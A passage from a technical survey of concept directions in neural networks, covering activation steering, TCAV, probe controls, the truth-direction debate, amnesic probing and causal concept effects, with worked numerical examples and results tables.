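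The methods so far mostly use the residual stream. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) look at smaller parts of the model called attention heads. Each transformer layer has several heads, and each head collects information from other tokens and adds its output to the residual stream. Li and colleagues wanted the LLaMA model to answer more truthfully on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They combined the questions with true and false answers to make 5,918 question-answer pairs, and trained a separate probe on each head's output at the last token. Many probes did no better than chance, while the best reached 83.3 percent accuracy on held-out pairs.

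Li and colleagues used the probes to decide where to intervene, choosing the 48 heads whose probes were most accurate. They then compared several directions for shifting the outputs of these heads, each at its own best strength. They scored the results by multiplying the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. The unmodified model scored 30.5 percent, random directions 31.2 percent, the probe weights 34.8 percent and the difference of means 42.3 percent. The probe weights, which were trained to separate true from false answers, were much less effective for steering than the difference of means, although both came from the same examples. Moving along the probe's weights is the most efficient way to change the probe's output, but the rest of the model need not respond to the same direction.

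A second probe, restricted to directions perpendicular to the first, also separated true from false answers better than chance. Li and colleagues conclude that truth occupies a subspace with several dimensions. If so, any single "truth direction" captures only part of it.

An older method does without contrasting examples at first. Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, start with a random vector z and adjust it by gradient descent until adding it makes GPT-2, a small language model, produce a chosen sentence. With x₁ to x_T for the tokens of the sentence, they look for

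z* = argmax over z of Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, z)

which is the vector that makes the sentence most probable while the model's own weights stay fixed. When they added the vector in the sixth or seventh of the model's 12 layers, it reproduced the sentences almost perfectly.

Turner and colleagues cite this work for the term "steering vector", but each vector here represents a sentence, not a concept. To obtain a concept direction, Subramani and colleagues used an optimiser to find vectors for 100 positive and 100 negative restaurant reviews, then subtracted one average from the other. This is again a difference of means, but it uses optimised vectors instead of activations produced by texts. An optimiser can choose any values that have the desired effect, including ones that no ordinary text would produce, so these vectors reveal less about how the model represents sentiment when it reads.

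### Adding a direction and projecting it out

Let h be the activation vector at one token (not the function h in the TCAV formula), v the concept direction and α the steering strength. Steering replaces h with

h′ = h + αv

If h = (1, 2), v = (2, 0) and α = 1.5, the new vector is h + αv = (4, 2). A negative α moves the activations away from the concept.

The other common operation, projection, removes the direction altogether:

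h′ = h − (h · v / v · v) v

In the example, h · v is 2 and v · v is 4, so the formula subtracts half of v, and (1, 2) becomes (0, 2). Projection would also turn (5, 2) and (−3, 2) into (0, 2), because it changes each input by an amount that depends on how much of the direction the input contains, whereas addition moves every input by the same amount.

Zou and colleagues propose stimulating or suppressing a direction to test whether it affects the output, and removing it to test whether the model depends on it. They liken removal to lesion studies in neuroscience. They also cite earlier work on probes by Yanai Elazar and others (2021), which showed that projecting out probe directions can lower performance on some tasks. However, removal sets the component along v to 0, which is not always a neutral value. If activations on ordinary text average 5 along v, setting that component to 0 creates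 an unusual state, and performance may drop for that reason rather than because the concept was lost.

Zou and colleagues also use a conditional version, h′ = h + sign(h · v) v, which adds v when h · v is positive and subtracts v when it is negative. With v = (2, 0), it turns (1, 2) into (3, 2) and (−1, 2) into (−3, 2).

Zhang and colleagues let the probe set the strength. They choose a target probability and calculate the smallest step that reaches it. To bring the probe's estimate down to p₀, they move along the unit-length CAV by

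ε = (s₀ − b − w · e) / ‖w‖

where s₀ is the score that the sigmoid converts into p₀. Suppose the probe has weights (2, 0) and no constant. It gives (1, 2) a score of 2, which is a probability of 0.88. A target of 0.5 requires a step of −1 and leads to (0, 2), the same point as projection. A target of 0.1 requires a step of about −2.1 and leads to (−1.1, 2), well past zero. If an input already meets the target, the method leaves it alone.

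This avoids steering harmless inputs unnecessarily, but the guarantee covers only the probe's estimate. A probability of 0.1 means that the probe at that layer no longer classifies the activations as toxic, but it does not directly measure whether the text is toxic. Zhang and colleagues extend the calculation to several concepts at once by finding the smallest total step that satisfies every probe's constraint. This accounts for overlap between directions, because the step for one concept also changes the other probes' scores.

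Methods also differ in where they add the vector and in what a strength of 1 means:

| Method | Direction | Where it is added | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subramani and colleagues | Optimised for a sentence, then averaged and subtracted | A middle layer, at the first token or all tokens | Multiple of the difference between averages |
| Turner and colleagues | Difference for one prompt pair | One layer, from the start of the prompt | Multiple of the raw difference |
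| Li and colleagues | Difference of means for each head | Selected heads, as the model writes each token | Multiple of the head's standard deviation along the direction |
| Zou and colleagues | First principal component, or a contrast for each input | Chosen layers | Chosen coefficient |
| Panickssery and colleagues | Difference of means over answer letters | One layer, at every token after the prompt | Multiple of a vector rescaled to a common length across behaviours |
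| Zhang and colleagues | Normal of a probe | Chosen layers | Computed for each input |

A strength of 15 in one row therefore can't be compared with a strength of 2 in another. Even within one model, the same vector is smaller relative to the residual stream in later layers, because the stream's norm generally grows from layer to layer. Panickssery and colleagues chose their layer by trying every layer with the same multiplier, and acknowledge that the best multiplier might differ between layers.

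Layers near the middle usually work best. Panickssery and colleagues chose layer 13 for the smaller of two Llama 2 models and usually 14 or 15 for the larger. A vector computed at layer 13 also worked at other layers, and at some earlier ones it worked better than at layer 13, but its effect dropped steeply around layer 17. They suggest the model has already used the information by then. Subramani and colleagues could not steer GPT-2 well at either end of the network, and they suspect that too little computation remains after the last layer to turn a vector into a sentence.

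Adding the same vector at every token amounts to a small permanent edit of the model. Layers already add constants, called biases, to every input. Li and colleagues show that their shift can be folded into these biases, and they released a version of Llama 2 with the edit built in.

### A small slope and a large step

TCAV and steering can use the same vector v in different ways. Let g(α) be the logit for some output after adding αv to the model's activations. TCAV computes the slope g′(0) for each input, which describes the effect of an infinitely small step along v, and counts the inputs with a positive slope. In steering, researchers set α to a value such as 1, 2 or 15 and examine the text the model generates.

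If g is a straight line over the whole range of steering strengths, then g(α) = g(0) + α g′(0), and the slope at zero predicts the result of any step in that range. Otherwise, the slope can overestimate or underestimate the result. When g(α) = α − α², the slope at zero is 1, so TCAV counts the concept as raising the logit for that input. But the logit rises only up to a strength of 0.5, and at a strength of 2 it is 2 points lower than before steering. When g(α) is 0 up to a strength of 1 and α − 1 beyond it, the slope at zero is 0 and TCAV measures no effect, yet a strength of 3 raises the logit by 2.

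Most transformers, including GPT-2 and Llama, rescale a copy of the residual stream to a standard size before each layer uses it, which is one source of curvature. In the earlier example, steering changed (1, 2) to (4, 2), which is twice as long. Rescaling (4, 2) to the original length gives (2, 1), so the second coordinate of the next layer's input falls from 2 to 1, although v is zero in that coordinate. At a strength of 15, it would fall to about 0.14. A large step therefore weakens everything else in the stream even when the direction carries only its own concept, so side effects of strong steering are not always a sign of entanglement.

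The multiple-choice results of Panickssery and colleagues show a nonlinear response to steering at modest strengths. They measured the average probability that the larger Llama 2 model gave to the answer matching a behaviour, at strengths of −1, 0 and 1. For corrigibility, the probabilities were 0.45, 0.57 and 0.83, so adding the vector had more than twice the effect of subtracting it. Converting logits to probabilities can't explain the difference, since that conversion shrinks changes as probabilities approach 1. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, the probabilities were 0.56, 0.63 and 0.60. Both adding and subtracting the vector made sycophancy less likely, although with 50 test questions the drop from 0.63 to 0.60 could be chance.

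Generated text makes a model's response to a steering vector look more abrupt than it is. Subramani and colleagues added a "negative" vector to the sentence "the taste is excellent!" The output didn't change at strengths of 0.5 and 1. At 1.5 the model repeated that the taste was bitter, and at 2 it wrote that the taste was unpleasant. They always chose the most probable next token, so the text changed only when a different token became the most probable. The logits could have changed linearly with strength throughout. Each new token also becomes part of the input for the next, so one early change can alter the rest of the paragraph.

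Strong steering could garble text even if every token's logit changed in proportion to the steering strength. The token whose logit rose fastest would eventually become the most likely one regardless of the prompt, and the model would tend to repeat it. A steering result therefore applies only to the strength tested. It neither confirms nor refutes a TCAV score, and a failure at one strength doesn't show what a smaller or larger step would do.

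### Attribute vectors in image generators

Researchers were adding concept directions to image-generating neural networks before TCAV existed. These networks turn a list of numbers, called a latent vector, into a picture. Many also have an encoder that converts a picture into a latent vector, so a user can encode a face, change the vector and generate a new version.

In *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric* (2015), Anders Larsen and others subtracted the average latent vector of faces without an attribute, such as eyeglasses, from the average for faces with it. Adding the difference to another face's latent vector produced an image of that face with eyeglasses. They took the idea from arithmetic on word vectors. They warned that the method would have trouble with attributes that tend to occur together, such as heavy makeup and lipstick.

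White (2016), in *Sampling Generative Networks*, encountered this problem in an online service that added and removed smiles. Removing a smile also made the face look more male, because women smiled more often than men in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with attribute labels. Of its faces, 17 percent were male and smiling, 25 percent male and not smiling, 31 percent female and smiling, and 27 percent female and not smiling.

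These figures allow an estimate of how much gender the smile vector contained. Men made up 35 percent of the smiling faces (17 of 48) and 48 percent of the others (25 of 52). If attributes simply add together in the latent space, with S for a pure smile and M for the difference between male and female faces, the difference of means is

(S + 0.35 M) − 0.48 M = S − 0.13 M

Adding a smile therefore also subtracts about an eighth of the male vector, and removing a smile adds the same amount. The smile vector would contain a much larger share of the open-mouth vector, about half, because mouths were open in 75 percent of the smiling faces and 23 percent of the others.

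White corrected this by duplicating photographs until all four combinations of smile and gender were equally common. Both averages then contain the same share of men, so M drops out, and the smile vector no longer altered gender. White used the same method to get separate controls for smiling and opening the mouth, even though the two are correlated in real faces and not just in this collection of photographs.

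Balancing works only for attributes that somebody has labelled. White also made a vector for removing blur, which brightened the pictures as well, apparently because CelebA's labellers were more likely to call dark photographs blurry. CelebA had no labels for brightness, so White took ordinary photographs, blurred copies with a filter, and took the difference between the two sets' averages. Each photograph and its copy differed only in blur, and the new vector did not brighten the pictures. These are contrast pairs, like the paired questions that Panickssery and colleagues used seven years later, though it is harder to guarantee that two versions of a text differ in only one way.

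Later work on faces encountered the same problem with classifier normals. *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2019) balanced its examples for smiling and gender, trained linear classifiers on their latent vectors, and added the classifiers' normals to faces in varying amounts. *Multi-Attribute Balanced Sampling for Disentangled GAN Controls* (2021) reports that a normal trained for one attribute also controls the attributes most correlated with it, and recommends balancing every combination of attributes. This is manageable for three attributes, which have 8 combinations, but CelebA's 40 attributes have more than a trillion.

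Another remedy is to project one direction out of another. A paper in the symposium volume *Artificial Intelligence* (2020) describes how Yujun Shen and others used projection to separate correlated attributes, such as old age and eyeglasses. This avoids rebalancing the photographs, but the researcher still has to know which attribute is mixed into the original direction and have a good direction for that attribute.

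### What the steering papers cite

Kim and colleagues suggested in 2017 that TCAV might yield new insights when applied to other data, including sequences. Steering methods for language models seem to follow that suggestion, but most of the early papers, including those by Turner and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Panickssery and colleagues, do not cite TCAV. The omission is most surprising in the paper by Li and colleagues, because two of its five authors, Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas, had also worked on TCAV. Li and colleagues cite Alain and Bengio for the probes, and Subramani and colleagues and Turner and colleagues for steering.

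Turner and colleagues name word vectors and image generators as forerunners, citing Larsen and White. They also cite the Plug and Play Language Model, by Sumanth Dathathri and others, as an early example in language models. It used a separate classifier for each attribute to adjust the activations as the model generated text. Panickssery and colleagues build on the work of Turner, Li, Zou and their colleagues.

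Zou and colleagues cite TCAV, Net2Vec and Network Dissection as earlier work on locating concepts in networks. They list image generators separately, because researchers had used such representations there for editing. This matches their paper's division between reading a concept and controlling it, with TCAV under reading.

The papers' citations suggest that word vectors led to measurement through CAVs and, separately, to steering through image generators. Citations are an imperfect record of influence, especially when researchers move between fields, as Wattenberg and Viégas did. But entanglement was a known problem for steering from the start, since both image papers that Turner and colleagues cite describe it, and White's gives a correction.

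The name CAV is still used mostly in work on measurement, such as Wenkmann and Garreau's 2025 study of variability and α-TCAV in 2026. Zhang and colleagues, however, use it for steering and say that TCAV inspired their method. They also write that CAVs are widely adopted in language model tasks, but two of their three examples are in-context vectors and function vectors, which they describe only as similar to CAVs. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* instead calls its directions "concept vectors".

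## Classifier accuracy as evidence, and the controls it needs

Researchers who compute a concept direction usually check first how accurately a linear classifier separates the concept from everything else. This accuracy needs to be measured on examples the classifier hasn't seen and compared with a baseline. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) fitted classifiers for 148 concepts, using 100 images for each, and every classifier separated its own training images perfectly. The classifiers would have done so even with random labels, because the layer had about 100,000 activations, far more than the number of training images.

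### Accuracy by layer

Kim and colleagues used held-out accuracy to estimate where in a network each concept becomes readable. Classifiers for colours were accurate in every layer, while those for people and objects were less accurate in early layers than in later ones. This fits the usual picture of image classifiers, in which early layers detect simple features such as edges and later layers combine them into objects. Kim and colleagues treat the accuracies as rough lower bounds. A classifier trained on more examples, or a nonlinear one, might detect objects in earlier layers.

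Alain and Bengio had already found that probe accuracy rose with depth for a network's own output classes. In ResNet-50, which chooses among 1,000 classes, a probe's error fell from 99 percent on the raw pixels to 77 percent about halfway through the network and 31 percent at the last layer they probed. No layer can add information about the picture, so the later layers must make the existing information easier for a probe to use.

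They also put probes in a small digit-recognition network before training it. The probes' error still fell from 8 percent to 2 percent, thanks only to the random layers, so 98 percent probe accuracy on this task would not show that the network had learned anything. Colours are already easy to read from the pixels, so high accuracy for "red" in every layer may mean only that the network hasn't discarded the colour. The rise in accuracy for objects is better evidence of learning, but it doesn't show whether the classifier has found the object or the scene around it.

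### Concepts that are harder to learn than their classes

If a network recognizes a bathroom by first recognizing a toilet and a shower, then toilets and showers should be at least as easy to detect as bathrooms. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested this assumption by training a linear classifier for each Broden concept on activations from ResNet-18, a small image classifier. The paper compared the results with a network's performance on 365 scene classes, which researchers often explain with Broden concepts.

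Ramaswamy and colleagues measured average precision, which is high when the classifier scores pictures that contain the concept above those that don't. Average precision is lower for rare concepts even when the classifier is equally good, so they normalized it as if every concept and class had a frequency of 1 in 365. A random ranking would then get about 0.3 percent. The median was 7.6 percent for the concepts and 37.5 percent for the scenes. On CUB, a collection of bird photographs with 200 classes, the medians were 2.3 percent for the concepts and 65.9 percent for the classes.

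Ramaswamy and colleagues also looked at IBD, a method that explains a prediction as a weighted sum of concept vectors plus a remainder. The class "bathroom" scored 43.3 percent. The five concepts with the largest weights in its explanation were all harder to detect: toilet (39.9), shower (18.8), countertop (12.6), bathtub (11.1) and screen door (9.6). In each of ten randomly chosen scenes, at least one of the top five concepts was harder to detect than the scene.

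They conclude that explanations should use only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. That may be too strict. The comparison favours the classes, because the network was trained to predict them, while the concepts were predicted by a linear classifier on its existing activations. A network could also recognize a bathroom from weak evidence of many fixtures, none of which it detects reliably. But the result is evidence against the simple account in which the network detects a shower and infers a bathroom. It also casts doubt on the vectors, because if a classifier for "shower" ranks pictures of showers poorly, its normal is a poor candidate for the shower direction, whatever its TCAV score.

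### Random labels and random images

High accuracy can also come from the probe rather than the network. With enough training data, a probe may learn a task that the activations were never organized to support. Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), using ELMo, a language model from 2018.

In one task, Hewitt and Liang trained a probe to predict each word's part of speech from its activations, choosing among 45 tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might be tagged as an adverb in every sentence. The random tags have no linguistic meaning, so the probe can succeed only by identifying the word and memorizing its tag. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

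They also tried predicting which word in the sentence each word depends on grammatically. For that control task, they again made a random choice for each word, so that it always pointed to itself, to the first word or to the last word. The table gives accuracies in percent.

| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
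| Part of speech | Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Grammatical dependency | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Grammatical dependency | Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

The linear probe and the large nonlinear one were almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the nonlinear probe learned random tags nearly as well as real ones, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Even the linear probe got 71 percent of the random tags right. Shrinking the hidden layer helped, but dropout, the usual method of limiting a probe, did not reliably help.

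The control also changed the comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2 percent) than on its second (96.6 percent), but selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4) than on the first (26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe guess the part of speech. A chart of accuracy by layer, like the one Kim and colleagues drew for images, can mislead in the same way if a shortcut is easier to use in some layers than in others.

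Critics have questioned what the random tags measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), by Tiago Pimentel and others, argues that "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one tag in the control task, so the best solution is pure memorization. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.5 percent on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. That gap, the probe's selectivity, was the smallest among the probes compared, although the paper's other tests ranked the probe as the most selective. A high control score does not always come from the probe, because the activations also encode the word's identity.

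Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) adds that random tags suit properties of single words, and that it is less clear how to apply the idea to whole sentences. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to control for a suspected shortcut. It trains probes to predict whether copying an activation vector from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among vectors at the same position, which leaves position as informative as before. The probes are scored by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. All 50 probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama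 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

TCAV's significance test repeats the analysis with different random images as negatives. This helps detect directions whose effect depends on which negatives were drawn, a problem that classifier accuracy can't reveal, but the test doesn't factor in how accurate the classifier is.

A control with random labels would add little for photographs. A word that occurs in the training sentences also turns up in the test sentences, so a probe can reuse the label it memorized for that word. A new photograph usually has no such link to an old one, so a classifier trained on random labels would get about half the new photographs right, and selectivity would be accuracy minus 50 points.

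Neither random labels nor TCAV's test detects entanglement between a concept and the things that usually appear with it. Suppose most photographs of horses show a pasture, and a classifier labelled "horse" detects pasture instead. Pasture doesn't predict random labels, so the control accuracy drops to chance and the classifier looks highly selective. The classifier also passes TCAV's test, because the horse photographs show pasture in every run and the scores are therefore consistent.

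### Accurate classifiers that detect the background

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues looked for this error in a late layer of ResNet-50. They chose 148 kinds of object from Broden, including cars, dogs and buildings. For each kind, they trained a classifier on 50 images with the object and 50 without it, then collected 50 more images without the object that the classifier mistook for positives. They trained a second classifier to separate these false positives from ordinary negatives and tested it on the original concept.

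The second classifier averaged 74 percent accuracy without ever seeing a labelled example of the concept, compared with 81 percent for the standard one. The normals of the two classifiers had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. The CAVs for sinks and toilets, which tend to appear in the same rooms, reached only 0.44. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues infer that much of a standard CAV's accuracy comes from spurious correlations with features that predict the object but are not part of it.

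The experiment shows that a misdirected classifier can be accurate, but the 0.62 is harder to interpret because some similarity is built into the design. The researchers trained the second classifier to separate the first classifier's false positives from the first classifier's negative training images, which the first classifier already does perfectly. The second would therefore tend to resemble the first even if the first had made its mistakes for no systematic reason. Some of the false positives may also have looked like the concept, as a truck looks like a car.

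Their alignment metrics test the inference more directly. For "hard accuracy", they replace the background of each test image with a random one that doesn't contain the object. A classifier that recognizes horses should still detect a horse on a beach, while one that recognizes pasture should fail. The segmentation score divides the classifier's evidence for the concept among positions in the image and measures the share inside the object's outline. The table gives both metrics as percentages, and chance accuracy is 50%.

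| Direction | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Evidence inside the outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier normal | 82.9 | 55.1 | 16.1 |
| Difference of means | 80.4 | 53.5 | 14.3 |
| Trained to match outlines | 63.3 | 59.0 | 23.1 |
| Classifier normal, same weights at every position | 84.8 | 57.1 | 18.6 |
| Trained to match outlines, same weights at every position | 72.8 | 60.7 | 22.5 |

Standard CAVs lose most of their advantage over guessing when the background changes. Part of the drop may occur because an object pasted onto a random scene looks odd, but directions trained on outlines lose much less. These directions have the lowest ordinary accuracy and the highest hard accuracy, so choosing a direction by ordinary accuracy would pick the wrong one. The segmentation score is weaker evidence because each position in a late layer responds to a wide area of the image, so a response that appears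 outside the outline may still come from the object.

The remaining metric, augmentation robustness, measures how nearly perpendicular the CAV is to the change in activations when someone flips the image, removes its colour, adds noise or swaps the background. All the methods score above 0.9 out of 1, but a random direction in a layer of 100,000 dimensions would score about 0.997, because it is almost perpendicular to nearly every other direction. Researchers can use the metric to compare methods, but a high score is not evidence that a direction represents its concept.

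Visualizations showed the same problem as the hard accuracies. CAVs for cars responded to roads and vegetation, and CAVs for buildings often responded to the upper corners of the picture, apparently detecting sky. The directions still carried some information about their concepts. Small steps along the "dog" direction raised the output for dog breeds about 70 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for most unrelated classes. In several late layers, however, dog breeds did not stand out from other classes. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues attribute this to poor alignment, since concepts generally become easier to separate in later layers. The common practice of picking the layer with the most accurate classifier can therefore lead to a worse direction.

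### The dispute over a truth direction

A probe trained to detect truth in a language model could instead detect associations between words, because the words of a true statement such as "Paris is in France" also tend to occur together.

*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) argues that large enough language models represent the truth of a statement linearly, along a truth direction. Its evidence comes from visualizations, probes and interventions on sets of true and false statements. It also reports that a difference-of-means method finds truth directions better than other linear probes do.

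Negation is a good test of a truth probe, because "Paris is not in France" keeps the association between "Paris" and "France" but is false. Levinstein and Herrmann reported in 2024 that probes trained on statements without "not" failed on the negated versions, so these otherwise accurate probes had apparently learned something narrower than truth.

Newer results suggest that the failure depends on the model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested whether probes transfer to negated statements on six topics. Probes succeeded on none of the topics for Llama-2-7B, four each for Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five for Llama-3.1-70B, and all six for its instruction-tuned version. In the more capable models, the choice of probe made little difference.

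How well a probe generalizes also depends on its layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements at every layer. From layer 4 onward, they were nearly perfect on new statements of the same kind. But on the negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones, as would happen if the "not" were ignored. Probes from the middle layers handled negation well. Accuracy on the original kind of statement was about as high at layer 4 as in the middle layers, so it could not have shown which probes had found truth.

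These results answer the objection from negation for capable models and suitable layers, but a truth direction should also carry over from one kind of question to another. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes often failed to transfer between tasks in three models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters. Probes with more similar directions transferred better (a correlation of 0.59), and the paper attributes the failures to the differences in direction. Some correlation is inevitable, since two nearly parallel directions rank statements in nearly the same order. Differences between probes also don't rule out a shared truth direction, because each probe may have combined it with clues specific to its task, as the "horse" classifier combines horses with pasture.

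A model could plausibly develop a truth direction because it helps predict text. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on artificial text in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false ones with other false ones. The model first memorized individual facts, and much later learned to separate true from false statements linearly. This improved its predictions, because a false statement was likely to be followed by more false ones. The experiment shows one way a truth direction can arise, but doesn't show that large models all acquire it this way.

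The evidence now favours a modest version of the original claim. A linear probe on the middle layers of a capable model can classify simple factual statements, including negated ones, as true or false. Researchers have not shown that a single direction represents truth across tasks, and a probe trained on one list of facts is a poor basis for judging a model's answers to a different kind of question.

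### Decodable but not used

Even when a probe has found the right concept, the model may not use it. Belinkov calls this disconnect between the probe and the model a main limitation of the method. He cites an experiment by Abhilasha Ravichander and others, who trained models on data in which every example had the same value of some linguistic property. The property was therefore useless for the task, but probes could still learn to predict it from the models' activations.

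In amnesic probing, researchers remove a property from a model's activations and see whether the model gets worse at its task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) applied this to BERT, a 2018 language model that predicts words from their context, in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained linear classifiers for a property on the last layer's activations, projected out the directions those classifiers used, and repeated this until new classifiers did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94 percent of words correctly when it could see the word itself.

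| Property | Probe accuracy | Words correct after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes identified phrase boundaries with accuracy well above the 59 percent expected from guessing, but removing the boundary information did not make BERT worse at predicting words. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT had used this information in earlier layers. When they hid the word to be predicted, which is closer to how BERT was trained, removing information about where phrases end lowered prediction accuracy slightly, from 57.7 to 56.2 percent. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation (0.09) with the drop in prediction accuracy after removal, though six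 properties are too few to rule out a relationship.

The removal method later turned out to be crude. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three of the properties. The original method needed 779 projections to remove grammatical dependencies, although BERT's activation vectors have only 768 dimensions. For two of the three properties, removing random directions lowered accuracy more than removing the property did, so the drop in accuracy was not evidence that BERT used those properties.

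They then projected out 12 difference-of-means directions, one for each part of speech. Word prediction accuracy fell from 94.1 to 86.9 percent, while removing 12 random directions left it at 94.1. BERT therefore seems to use parts of speech, but the drop is about 7 points, compared with the 32 that Elazar and colleagues had measured. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues got similar results with LEACE, which provably removes all the information a linear probe could read.

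They did not have the data to repeat the tests on phrase boundaries. But the original method's flaw is that it removes too much, and that cannot explain why removing phrase boundaries did no harm. BERT might still use phrase boundaries encoded nonlinearly in the last layer, which the projections would have left intact. Apart from that possibility, the finding that phrase boundaries are decodable but not used is more secure than the original estimates of how much BERT relies on the other properties.

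## Experiments in which the right answer is known

Nobody knows in advance which concepts an ordinary network relies on, so an unexpected TCAV score is hard to judge. Kim and colleagues had this problem with a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. For mild disease, TCAV gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with moderate disease. The network often graded mild cases as moderate, so the score may well have been right. Without that pattern of errors, nobody could have told whether the network or TCAV was wrong.

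Researchers can avoid this problem by building the images themselves. If they decide which concepts appear with which class, or change one concept and keep the rest of the image the same, they can check a score against what the network does.

### Captions on cabs and cucumbers

In one such experiment, from the TCAV paper, Kim and colleagues wrote captions into pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. The noise level was the probability that a random word, such as "rabbit", replaced the correct caption, so at a noise level of 0 every cab carried the word "cab". They trained four networks, each on pictures with a different noise level. A network could learn to recognize the object, read the caption, or do both.

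To find out whether each network had learned to use the object or the caption, they tested it on pictures without captions. If accuracy stayed high, the network must have been able to use the object. They then computed one CAV from pictures of each class and another from captioned pictures in which they had shuffled every pixel outside the caption.

The TCAV scores agreed with the accuracies. The networks recognized cabs without captions at every noise level, and the TCAV score for the cab images was always high. For cucumbers, the networks sometimes relied on the caption and sometimes on the object. As the captions became less reliable, accuracy on caption-free cucumbers rose, and so did the TCAV score for the cucumber images. Kim and colleagues give no corresponding result for zebras.

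The experiment supports TCAV, but the test was lenient. Accuracy on pictures without captions measures whether the object is enough for the network to classify them. A network that can recognize a cab from either the object or the caption would score perfectly on these pictures, even if captions still affected its predictions. The two concepts are also unusually easy to separate. The caption occupies its own part of the picture, so shuffling the other pixels gives examples of the word "cab" without a cab, which nobody can do for stripes and the savannah.

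### A colour that the network ignores

Two years later, Been Kim, the first author of the TCAV paper, helped write a paper that found a serious failure. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define a concept's importance as the change in the network's output when the concept appears or disappears and everything else stays the same:

CaCE = E[ f(I) | do(C = 1) ] − E[ f(I) | do(C = 0) ]

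Here f(I) is the network's output for image I, and E is the average over images. The notation do(C = 1) means intervening to put the concept into the image, rather than selecting images that already contain it.

In the simplest images used by Goyal and colleagues, there is a single bar, red or green, which the network has to classify as horizontal or vertical. Suppose there are equal numbers of horizontal and vertical bars, and 60 percent of the horizontal ones and 40 percent of the vertical ones are red. A network that uses only orientation will classify 60 percent of the red bars and 40 percent of the green ones as horizontal, a difference of 0.2. But the causal effect of colour is zero, because repainting a bar never changes the network's output. Goyal and colleagues could calculate this effect exactly because they could repaint every bar.

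In one version of the data, 90 percent of the horizontal bars were red and 90 percent of the vertical bars were green. The network still learned to ignore colour, and repainting the bars did not change its predictions, but TCAV gave colour a score of 1.0, the highest possible.

The table gives more of Goyal and colleagues' results. Some of the bathroom and shower pictures had a pasted-in object that they could add or remove. The network classified the faces as women or men, and they changed the hair colour with an image generator, so the effects for faces are estimates.

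| Images | Concept | Share with the concept in each class | Effect of changing it | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | Red | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| Bars | Red | 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| Bars | Red | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Bathrooms and showers | Pasted object | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| Bathrooms and showers | Pasted object | 99% and 50% | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| Bathrooms and showers | Pasted object | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 1.00 |
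| Faces | Blonde hair | 60% and 40% | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| Faces | Blonde hair | 99% and 50% | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| Faces | Blonde hair | 99% and 1% | 0.52 | 1.00 |

Goyal and colleagues conclude that TCAV overestimates the importance of correlated concepts. However, the effect is a change in the network's output, while the TCAV score is a share of images, so a score of 0.96 is not "too high" for an effect of 0.39. TCAV ranked the effects correctly within each set of images. But effects from 0.18 to 0.69 all scored at least 0.94, which makes a modest influence look like a dominant one, and a colour with no effect scored 0.76.

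They suggest that TCAV wrongly scored colour as important because colour was correlated with class. This fits their report that colour's score was zero once they made the colours equally common in both classes. On Kim and colleagues' scale, a concept with no effect scores about 0.5, so the zero may stand for a non-significant score. But the network may instead have been slightly sensitive to colour. A very confident network can give the same answer for red and green bars while its logit still rises slightly with redness, which is enough for a high TCAV score.

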